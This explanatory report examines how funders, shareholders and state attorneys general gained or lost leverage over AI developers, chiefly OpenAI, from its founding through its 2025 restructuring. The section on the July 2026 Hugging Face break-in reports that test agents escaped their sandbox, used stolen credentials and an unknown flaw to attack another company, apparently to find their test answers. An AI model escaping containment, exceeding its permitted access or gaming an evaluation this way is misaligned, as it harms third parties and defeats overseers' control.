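Suppose oil shares make up 5 per cent of the stock market, and investors with a fifth of all the money in the market sell theirs. The remaining investors must now hold all the oil shares, so oil rises from 5 per cent of their portfolios to 6.25 per cent (5 ÷ 0.8). They will want a higher return for the extra risk. But oil shares mostly rise and fall with the rest of the market, so much of that risk is risk they would be carrying anyway. If the correlation between the two is 0.9, only 19 per cent of the variation in oil shares (1 − 0.9²) is separate from the market. If investors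 normally want an extra 6 per cent a year for holding shares instead of safe assets, the increase in the return they require from oil shares is:

6% × 1.25% × 0.19 ≈ 0.014%

A company that needed to earn 8 per cent on a $1 billion project would now need to earn 8.014 per cent, which is about $140,000 more a year. If investors with half of all the money refused to own oil shares, the required return would still rise by less than 0.06 percentage points.

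The calculation assumes that the remaining investors don't mind owning oil shares and can easily buy more of them. Selling may have a larger effect if the company is small and has few possible backers, or if the sale persuades banks, employees or voters to turn against the company. ExxonMobil has many possible backers, and in recent years it has bought back its own shares instead of selling new ones.

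Sellers also give up their votes, often to someone who cares less about the issue. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022), which takes its terms from Hirschman, compares selling with voting in a model of companies that harm others. If most investors care at least a little about that harm, voting achieves the best outcome for society and selling does not. If most are purely selfish, they will outvote the rest, so selling does more good, though usually not enough to reach the best outcome.

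Voting can work even when shareholders care only slightly about other people, because each shareholder bears a tiny part of the cost. Suppose a clean-up would cost a company $10 million and prevent $30 million of harm to others. A shareholder who owns one ten-thousandth of the company would lose $1,000, while society would gain a net $20 million. If she values each dollar of that gain at one-hundredth of a cent, it is worth $2,000 to her, so she votes for the clean-up. A fund manager voting on behalf of millions of savers may not reason this way, since its legal duty is usually to their financial interests.

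### When the founder has most of the votes

Engine No. 1 could win because each ExxonMobil share carries one vote. Some technology companies also issue super-voting shares, which carry several votes each and usually belong to the founders. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares and its founder owns 100 of them, with ten votes each. The founder then has 1,000 votes to everyone else's 900, and can win every ordinary vote while owning a tenth of the company.

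Founders hold most of the votes at two of the largest AI developers. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 per cent of the votes with around 13 per cent of the shares.

In May 2024 Arjuna Capital, which ExxonMobil was still suing, asked Meta's shareholders to support a proposal for an annual report on the risk of its generative AI spreading false information. The proposal received about 17 per cent of the votes cast. Because some other shareholders did not vote, Zuckerberg's shares accounted for roughly two-thirds of the votes cast. If he voted all of them against the proposal, about half of the remaining votes supported it. At ExxonMobil, that much support would have made the result close. Meta's other shareholders have also repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but that cannot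 pass without Zuckerberg's support either.

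## OpenAI's donors, investors and cloud partner

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders who could vote out its directors. In 2019 it added a company that could take investment, but the nonprofit's board controlled that company and capped what investors could earn. Until late 2025, funders therefore had to negotiate for any influence over OpenAI.

A foundation, a founding donor, a cloud computing company and a group of later investors all funded OpenAI. Over that period, its other sources of money grew from tens of millions of dollars to tens of billions. Comparing these funders therefore gives an unusually clear view of how a funder's leverage changes when the recipient has better alternatives.

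### A foundation buys a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. The foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what the money would pay for. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. The foundation also hoped to learn about the field and get to know its leading researchers.

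The grant bought access, and no payment depended on OpenAI doing a set amount of safety work. This kept C low, since young organisations often give board seats to large backers. The foundation noted OpenAI's significant income from other sources and said it was comfortable with the share of funding it was providing. Many foundations prefer not to supply most of a grantee's budget, but OpenAI's other income also made the foundation's money easier to replace.

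OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI said in March 2024 that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was therefore more than a fifth of all donations. OpenAI spent around $30 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's first-year payment covered about a third of that.

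The foundation might have been able to ask for more than a seat. But someone who later went through the correspondence and discussed it with Karnofsky thought that, without the grant, OpenAI would have raised its next funding round sooner. By this account, Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, was happy for the foundation to join but did not mind if it declined.

The prospect of renewal was the closest thing to a condition on Open Philanthropy's grant. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a fuller one after three years. It would ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing risks from AI, and whether the foundation's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one. OpenAI could pass the first test without changing anything for the foundation's sake, and neither test required a specific action. By the time the grant ran out in 2020, Microsoft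 had promised OpenAI $1 billion, a hundred times the foundation's annual payment, so a threat not to renew would have had little influence.

Personal ties may have weakened the threat further. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky probably knew more about OpenAI than most directors know about their organisations, but a public break would have been awkward.

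### What the seat achieved

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left OpenAI and helped found its rival Anthropic. He later said in an interview that taking part in OpenAI's early decisions had been important and brought benefits, and that it was highly debatable whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. People familiar with the grant say he got the other leaders to spend more time on safety and governance. One recalled hearing that the seat had led to good changes that a confidentiality agreement kept the foundation from describing, but outsiders can't check this.

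Some of the grant's defenders pointed to OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over four years. OpenAI made this promise two years after Karnofsky left its board. Its total computing power was growing so fast that a fifth of the 2023 amount would soon be a small part of it. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work, so any influence the board seat had on the promise did not last.

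Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy was giving OpenAI public support as well as money. The $30 million grant was only 3 per cent of what OpenAI expected to have, so he reasoned that OpenAI must have wanted something else from the deal. Open Philanthropy was known for its concern about AI risk, and by his count the grant was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined, so he expected later donors and job applicants to take it as an endorsement. Readers replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and that pledges are not the same as money received.

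Hoffman answered that if the cash did matter, the foundation had helped to expand an organisation that he believed was making AI more dangerous. The grant's defenders have trouble answering both objections at once. If OpenAI could easily have raised the money elsewhere, the grant did little to speed it up, but the foundation's endorsement was then a larger part of what OpenAI received. If the cash was hard to replace, the foundation had real leverage in 2017 and used it to get only a board seat.

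Neither argument proves the grant was a mistake. A board seat can be worth $30 million to a funder that expects an organisation to become extraordinarily important, even if the chance of influencing it is small.

### Elon Musk and the unwritten conditions

Musk helped found OpenAI and was its largest early donor. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts his contributions at $38 million, though his lawyer had earlier said about $45 million.

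Musk tried to use this money as leverage while he was still giving it. By OpenAI's account, the founders agreed in 2017 that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough capital, and Musk wanted to own a majority of it, control the board and be chief executive. He stopped paying during the talks, and another donor covered the salaries. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), his last proposals, in early 2018, were to take a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or to fold OpenAI into his car company Tesla. The other founders refused, and Musk left the board that year. His threat to withhold money was credible, but OpenAI had another donor who was willing to pay.

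In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports his claim that he donated on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. The main legal question was whether these conditions had created a charitable trust, which requires the recipient to use the money for a stated charitable purpose. A court can enforce such a trust even after the recipient has spent the money.

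No contract or gift agreement set out the terms on which Elon Musk says he gave money to OpenAI. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found some evidence in the founders' emails that they had made specific commitments when seeking his money, but not enough to stop OpenAI's restructuring before a trial (Courthouse News). She called the outcome a "toss-up". She had also asked why Musk gave tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer replied that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025).

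The judge later let the case go to trial. She also ruled that Musk could try to enforce his conditions even though he had given the money through an intermediary. This ruling matters to other donors because many large gifts are also made through intermediaries.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury in Oakland took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge immediately accepted it and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft for helping OpenAI break the alleged trust. The cut-off dates for the three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022. The claim about the trust had a three-year limit, so any harm had to date from after August 2021. OpenAI had set up its for-profit company in 2019, and Musk had made his last contribution in 2020.

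The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reproduces the verdict form, which shows answers only about timing. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal would be difficult to win. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge considered the timing a question of fact and thought a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury.

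Musk had asked the court to redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. If OpenAI's directors saw a 2 per cent chance of losing the $150 billion, the expected loss was $3 billion, far more than Musk had donated. However, Musk had run a competing AI company since 2023, and OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. If the directors expected him to keep suing whatever they did, s was close to t and the suit gave them little reason to change their plans.

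OpenAI changed its plans during the case. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) called the restructuring it disclosed in September 2025 "substantially different" from the one Musk had first asked the court to stop. The suit may have contributed to the change, especially after the judge indicated she would be inclined to block the original plan if a trust existed. However, two state attorneys general were reviewing the same plan, and OpenAI needed their agreement.

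A written contract would have helped Musk in court, but the usual kind, which lets a donor reclaim a gift if its terms are broken, might not have changed what OpenAI did. Even if Musk could have reclaimed his full $38 million when OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, Microsoft's first investment that year was 26 times that amount, so OpenAI could have repaid him and gone ahead. To keep OpenAI a nonprofit, he would have needed a written right to veto changes to its structure, agreed while it still depended on his money, and he would have needed to use it promptly.

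### What Microsoft held

Microsoft has invested around $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks*. It also supplied computing power that no donor could. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for months, and few companies could provide them. For several years Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider.

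In return, Microsoft received a licence to use OpenAI's models in its own products, the exclusive right to sell access to them through its cloud service, Azure, and a share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI also got a share of some of Microsoft's revenue. The nonprofit kept one important form of control, because Microsoft's rights did not extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. OpenAI defined AGI roughly as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran the company.

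### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They announced only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the company the same day. Microsoft heard the news minutes before the public did, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was reportedly furious.

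The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and as directors of a nonprofit they owed no duty to maximise investors' returns. By Monday Nadella had offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new AI research group at Microsoft, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the letter. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

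Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable. Suppose an engineer owns shares worth $1 million if OpenAI keeps most of its staff and nothing if it does not, and another company offers her the same salary. She will stay if she expects only a tenth of her colleagues to leave, because going with them would mean giving up $1 million. If she expects nine-tenths to leave, the shares will be worthless whatever she does, so she loses nothing by going. From the letter, hundreds of employees learned at once that most of their colleagues were prepared to leave. Far fewer could have been sure of this without an employer able to take all of them. Many also had money at stake in a planned sale of employee shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, which the dismissal had put in doubt.

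Microsoft could have continued much of the work itself. It owned the computers, and its licence covered OpenAI's existing models. Nadella said in an interview that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". The news site Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft had promised in January 2023, and that much of the investment was to come as computing. Microsoft could therefore still withhold most of its investment.

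The board could threaten to let OpenAI collapse rather than give in. Directors of an ordinary company would not carry out such a threat, but OpenAI's might have, because their duty was to a mission. The threat failed because collapse would not have served the mission either, since the same people would have built the same kind of models at Microsoft without a nonprofit board to supervise them.

The directors also had few allies. They had prepared in secret, apparently because they feared that Altman would organise against them if he found out, so staff and investors had to choose a side without first hearing the case for dismissing him. The directors gave little explanation afterwards. If they had published their evidence and lined up a respected successor, they might have kept more of the staff, although they would still have had to compete with the share sale and Microsoft's offer.

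Directors who can dismiss a chief executive control who holds the job, but they don't control employees who can leave or computers that belong to someone else. The board did get concessions in return for reinstating Altman. He and Brockman lost their board seats, Altman accepted an investigation by a law firm, and one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on. But in March 2024 the law firm found that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

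Microsoft got a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition regulators were looking into the partnership. It had already affected the outcome of the November 2023 leadership crisis without a vote. But Microsoft mainly wanted to keep the team together during that crisis, so the episode is weaker evidence that it could have pushed OpenAI into something the staff opposed.

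Helen Toner, one of the four directors, did not represent Open Philanthropy on the board, and its grant had ended by the time she joined, in the year Karnofsky left. Some people trace the dismissal back to the grant because she had once worked at the foundation.

### Investors set a deadline

By 2024 OpenAI wanted far more money than Microsoft alone would provide. New investors disliked the cap on their returns and the unusual rights they would get instead of ordinary shares. They agreed to invest before OpenAI changed these terms, but they made some of the money conditional on the change.

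| Funding round | Sum | Deadline for a new structure | If OpenAI missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, led by Thrive Capital | $6.6 billion, at a valuation of $157 billion | Two years | The investment could turn into debt |
| March 2025, led by SoftBank | Up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion | 31 December 2025 | SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion |

The New York Times reported the terms of the first round from documents it had seen, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, published the terms of the second. The penalty in the first round would have hurt OpenAI. Lenders, unlike shareholders, can demand repayment, and OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and had probably spent the money by then.

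SoftBank's terms were closer to a condition set in advance. SoftBank and its partners paid the first $10 billion in April 2025 and held back the other $30 billion until the end of the year. If OpenAI had not restructured by then, they could have cut the second payment to $10 billion.

OpenAI might have raised the missing $20 billion elsewhere, but probably on worse terms. At a valuation of $300 billion, $20 billion buys 6.7 per cent of the company. If other investors had valued it at only $200 billion because its structure was still unsettled, the same sum would have bought 10 per cent. The extra 3.3 per cent would be worth about $10 billion at the higher valuation, so B in the compliance inequality was about $10 billion on these assumed figures. Open Philanthropy's renewal had been worth at most a few tens of millions. SoftBank also looked likely to do what it had said in either case, since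 it had publicly announced what it would pay in each.

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, two months before the deadline. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The new corporation has ordinary shares and no cap on returns. SoftBank had paid the rest of its investment by the end of the year.

OpenAI's need for scarce capital therefore moved it towards the structure that investors wanted. Musk and Open Philanthropy had given money to a nonprofit whose obligations were to the public. Later investors used a much larger sum and a deadline to get OpenAI to remove the limits that had distinguished its commercial arm from an ordinary company.

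OpenAI's managers already wanted to restructure, so the investors' conditions were only part of the cause. In December 2024 the managers argued publicly that raising enough capital required conventional shares. The conditions may have helped them as an IMF agreement helped Uruguay's president, by letting them warn opponents that delay would cost $20 billion. The deadline probably affected the speed of the change more than whether it happened. OpenAI also kept some freedom over the details, because the investors insisted on ordinary shares but could accept a nonprofit that appointed the directors. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and SoftBank still went ahead.

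### The price of Microsoft's consent

SoftBank's deadline also strengthened Microsoft's position. OpenAI could not restructure until Microsoft agreed to exchange its existing rights for shares. If Microsoft had kept negotiating until January 2026, OpenAI could have lost $20 billion. A funder that sets a deadline can therefore give leverage to anyone whose consent the recipient needs to meet it.

OpenAI had some leverage of its own. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. Microsoft also wanted a deal, because its rights would lapse if OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI.

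Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced, Microsoft got about 27 per cent of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion, and rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI, so OpenAI's board could no longer end Microsoft's other rights on its own. Microsoft was also free to develop AGI alone or with other partners.

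Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, which had let it take any new contract before another supplier could. OpenAI could now release some models for anyone to download, develop some products with other companies, and sell to American national security agencies through any cloud. Within a week, OpenAI signed a $38 billion computing contract with Amazon.

The two companies changed their terms again six months later, and Microsoft (2026) announced the new terms on 27 April. In February OpenAI had made a further deal with Amazon, worth $50 billion. Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious* notes that Microsoft was reportedly considering legal action over it in March. OpenAI's head of revenue had also written in a leaked memo that the partnership with Microsoft had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are".

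| Subject | Terms from October 2025 | Terms from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Sales through other clouds | Allowed for some products and customers | Allowed for all products, which still normally appear on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030 whatever the technology does, up to a total cap |
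| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI from its revenue | Continue | End |

OpenAI gained the freedom to sell its models through the cloud providers its customers already use. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft revise AI pact* (2026) presents as the exchange for ending exclusivity. A finding that AGI had been reached would also no longer stop OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Outlook Business, citing a report based on one unnamed source, says those payments are capped at $38 billion.

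AGI no longer affects the payments. The original clause had given OpenAI's nonprofit board one way to keep its most powerful technology from a commercial partner. OpenAI gave up the clause in two steps, in exchange for things that helped it grow.

### Leverage as the alternatives grew

Open Philanthropy and Musk had the most leverage over OpenAI in its first three years, when they supplied about half of all the donations it ever received. Neither turned that leverage into a lasting right over its conduct. Open Philanthropy's board seat lasted only about four years, and Musk had to rely on old emails and a court to enforce any conditions he had set. After Microsoft invested in 2019, a gift of the same size would not have bought either donor the same influence.

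Microsoft was hardest to replace in November 2023, when it supplied OpenAI's computing and most of its capital and offered its staff jobs. Its leverage declined as Amazon and others offered computing and SoftBank offered money. Microsoft now depends on OpenAI too. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought it $10 billion of revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11 per cent of its total and more than it earned from Xbox or from search and advertising. Microsoft would put that revenue at risk if it cut OpenAI off. Despite losing leverage, it kept its long-term rights and its shares because it had secured them in contracts that OpenAI could not end alone.

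The investors of 2024 and 2025 used their leverage within about a year. They got the structure they had asked for and paid over the money that had given them influence. SoftBank can refuse to take part in a future round, but OpenAI has many more places to raise money. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public.

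A stock market listing would let OpenAI raise money from thousands of investors without depending on any one of them. They would own ordinary shares, but the nonprofit foundation would still appoint the directors. An outside shareholder trying to repeat Engine No. 1's campaign would therefore face much the same obstacle as at Meta, where the founder's votes decide who sits on the board.

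## Two state attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

The investors who set OpenAI a deadline for restructuring could provide money, but OpenAI also needed permission from Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, and Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware. Either could have asked a court to stop the plan. In October 2025 both agreed not to object, in return for commitments about safety and the nonprofit's control of the business. Just over a year later, Bonta sued OpenAI for endangering the public.

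### Why two state officials had a say

A charity has no owners who can sue if its directors sell its property too cheaply. The people it exists to help are often too scattered to sue, or have no legal right to. American states therefore make the attorney general responsible for protecting charitable property. Two attorneys general oversaw OpenAI because it was a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters in California.

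Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, so Attorney General Jennings was acting for "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California law makes the attorney general the main supervisor of charitable trusts, including nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

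These duties gave both officials consent power. Consent here meant not suing, rather than granting a licence, and OpenAI needed it because a lawsuit could have run past its investors' deadline. OpenAI could replace an investor, but nobody else could consent in place of Bonta or Jennings.

Under the figures assumed earlier, missing SoftBank's deadline would have cost OpenAI about $10 billion. If OpenAI's directors put the chance of missing it at 60 per cent without concessions and 5 per cent with them, concessions were worth up to $5.5 billion to the company (0.55 × $10 billion). The attorneys general could ask for terms on that scale while paying only for the review.

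The threat to object was also fairly believable, because an attorney general who lets a charity lose its property has failed at a legal duty. A foundation, by contrast, may pay for a project it cares about even after a refusal. However, California had an economic interest in keeping OpenAI happy. The agreement Bonta signed opens with several paragraphs on OpenAI's value to the state, including thousands of jobs and over $1 billion a year in economic benefits.

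### From the first plan to the second

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Jennings began a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan came out, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. California asked OpenAI to answer questions by 8 January 2025 about the plan, the value of OpenAI's assets and any asset transfers, according to The Markup (2025). The value mattered because a charity should get a fair price for giving up control of a valuable company.

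In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the first plan and proposed a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would control. In a letter to Bonta's office that month, OpenAI (2025) argued that the new arrangement could make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history.

Jennings's office said the change followed "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Officials have a reason to claim credit, and Musk's lawsuit added pressure for the same change. But OpenAI had announced a plan before the officials intervened, and the final version differed on the most important point. Few attempts to influence an AI developer leave such good evidence that outsiders changed its plans.

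The two attorneys general kept OpenAI waiting for another five months. In September 2025 they met the company and wrote to its board, citing news reports that linked chatbot conversations to recent suicides. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, they reminded the board that the plan "is subject to review" and urged it to "amplify safety". They were using a review of charitable property to press OpenAI on product safety, which would have been harder if OpenAI had wanted nothing from them.

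OpenAI formally notified California of the restructuring on 10 and 13 October. Attorney General Bonta's office signed an agreement dated 27 October, and OpenAI completed the restructuring the next day. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists three gains: protection for charitable assets, priority for safety, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.

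### California's terms, clause by clause

The agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), has 28 numbered clauses. The table covers those that matter most for leverage.

| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to | Type of term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and can remove them | Preserves a structure |
| 8 | On safety and security, the corporation's directors consider only the mission, not investors' interests | Binds conduct |
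| 9–11 | A safety committee of the nonprofit oversees the development and release of models, and can halt a release | Preserves a structure |
| 18 | Senior managers are available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year | Gives information |
| 19 | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for itself, or a headquarters outside California | Gives information |
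| 20 | The nonprofit pays for experts to help the attorney general review those changes | Gives information |
| 24 | The Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes | Preserves the agreement, by making it enforceable |
| 27 | The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing | Preserves the agreement |

Clause 2 protects the nonprofit's control of the corporation, which OpenAI conceded in May. That control comes from a special class of shares, called Class N, and lasts as long as the nonprofit holds them. Clause 7 also requires the nonprofit's approval for certain actions, such as changing the corporation's mission or selling its main assets. But the nonprofit's board can give up the Class N shares, and the attorney general cannot veto that decision.

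The nonprofit's control also depends on who sits on its board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review by campaigners a year after the agreement, counts eleven directors of the nonprofit, nine of whom also sit on the corporation's board. These nine are largely supervising themselves when the nonprofit supervises the corporation, and they can outvote the other two.

Clause 14 gave OpenAI a year to have at least one director, besides the chair of the safety committee, who served only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met this requirement in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, once a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. The campaigners call this the bare minimum. It was also what Bonta had asked for, and a company has little reason to do more than its supervisor asks.

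Clause 8 is the only one in the table that sets a direct rule for how directors act. It is hard to enforce because it governs what directors consider, and outsiders see only what they decide. A director could vote for a fast release for commercial reasons and say that it served the mission, and some would sincerely believe it. Thinking only about the mission would not necessarily make directors more cautious, because OpenAI's leaders have argued in public that spreading powerful AI widely makes the future safer, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) recounts.

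The safety committee has more concrete powers, including the power to halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its members. OpenAI must tell Bonta's office in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

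Most of this was already in place. The board gave the committee its powers in September 2024, Kolter already chaired it, and clause 9 describes its right to approve the corporation's safety decisions as "consistent with current practice". OpenAI therefore gave up little by agreeing. Bonta did gain something, because the board could previously have ended the practice on its own and now needs the state's consent to drop the agreement. However, the committee is not required to use its power to halt a release.

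Clauses 18 to 20 give Bonta's office information that an ordinary regulator might not get, but most of it concerns the company's structure. The 21 days of notice would let the attorney general go to court before a change took effect. He can also demand further information, and the 21 days do not start if the notice is incomplete. The nonprofit pays for the experts only when they work on changes that require this notice, so the state would have to pay for a specialist to examine how OpenAI tests its models. Selling shares to the public, which OpenAI has been preparing to do, also requires no notice unless it involves one of the listed changes.

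In return, Bonta promised in clause 22 not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI had not left out any material facts. He kept the right to sue over anything else.

### Delaware's terms

Jennings issued a statement of no objection with much the same conditions. The nonprofit keeps control, the mission stays the same, directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, and the safety committee can halt a release. Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, must not sit on the corporation's board. The nonprofit also gets access to the corporation's research, models and staff.

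The terms listed in the Delaware attorney general's announcement give her advance notice of significant governance changes, but they don't specify which changes count or set a 21-day notice period, as California's agreement does. They also don't include regular meetings or experts paid for by OpenAI. The two attorneys general coordinated their reviews, which stopped OpenAI from agreeing to lenient terms with one and using that agreement to pressure the other.

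### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agreement faced a serious test nine months later, in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating how well some of its experimental models could hack. It ran them as agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) inside a sandbox (a computing environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet). Hundreds of agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to KQED, OpenAI said the agents attacked Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to their test.

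The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. The company detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and later brought in outside groups to examine it.

Kolter's committee had authority over model development as well as release, so it could have set rules for this kind of testing. Its best-known power, to halt a release, could not stop models that escaped before release. A few days after the announcement, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident, but this does not show that the committee had closely examined the sandbox beforehand.

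California's agreement did not require OpenAI to report a loss of control to the state. Clause 18 mentions "timely information about its operations", but only in connection with preparing for the scheduled meetings.

States that had never made an agreement with OpenAI reacted just as fast. In August a coalition of states including Alabama and Iowa demanded transparency about the attack and told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to it. The Iowa Attorney General said OpenAI had mismanaged a security test. Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer protection law (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

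Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The regular meetings may have helped his office get involved that early, but they did not give him all the information he wanted.

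At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, and extended his inquiry to other cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information and had already strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings. Delaware also served a subpoena, as Baker reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

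### The lawsuit of November 2026

Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its corporation in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first brought by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations that follow, and OpenAI has had little time to answer them in detail.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. According to the complaint, the company had assured the public that it strictly controlled such tests, but in the weeks before the attack it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The complaint also says OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost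 control of agents more than 80 times during testing. An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese press report on the filing, says OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public.

The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports of lost control and does not mean 80 attacks on other organisations, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out.

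Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, had made a similar complaint in a letter to OpenAI, calling its answers to his questions insufficient and saying it had not released the logs he had asked for. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to withhold some material, such as keeping details of unfixed security flaws from attackers, and a court has yet to decide whether its response to the subpoenas was lawful.

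The lawsuit makes two claims, neither of them for breach of the 2025 agreement. The first uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and rests partly on OpenAI's statements about its safeguards. The second treats the testing as a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Both laws apply even to companies that have never signed an agreement with the state.

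Bonta could have taken a dispute about the agreement to the same court under clause 24, but he would have had trouble naming a clause that OpenAI had broken. The agreement does not require secure testing, and it sets no penalty for a breach. The general laws offer much more. Bonta is asking for:

- an order that OpenAI stop breaking the law and test and develop its models safely
- the return of money or property that it gained through unfair competition
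- the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct
- penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation

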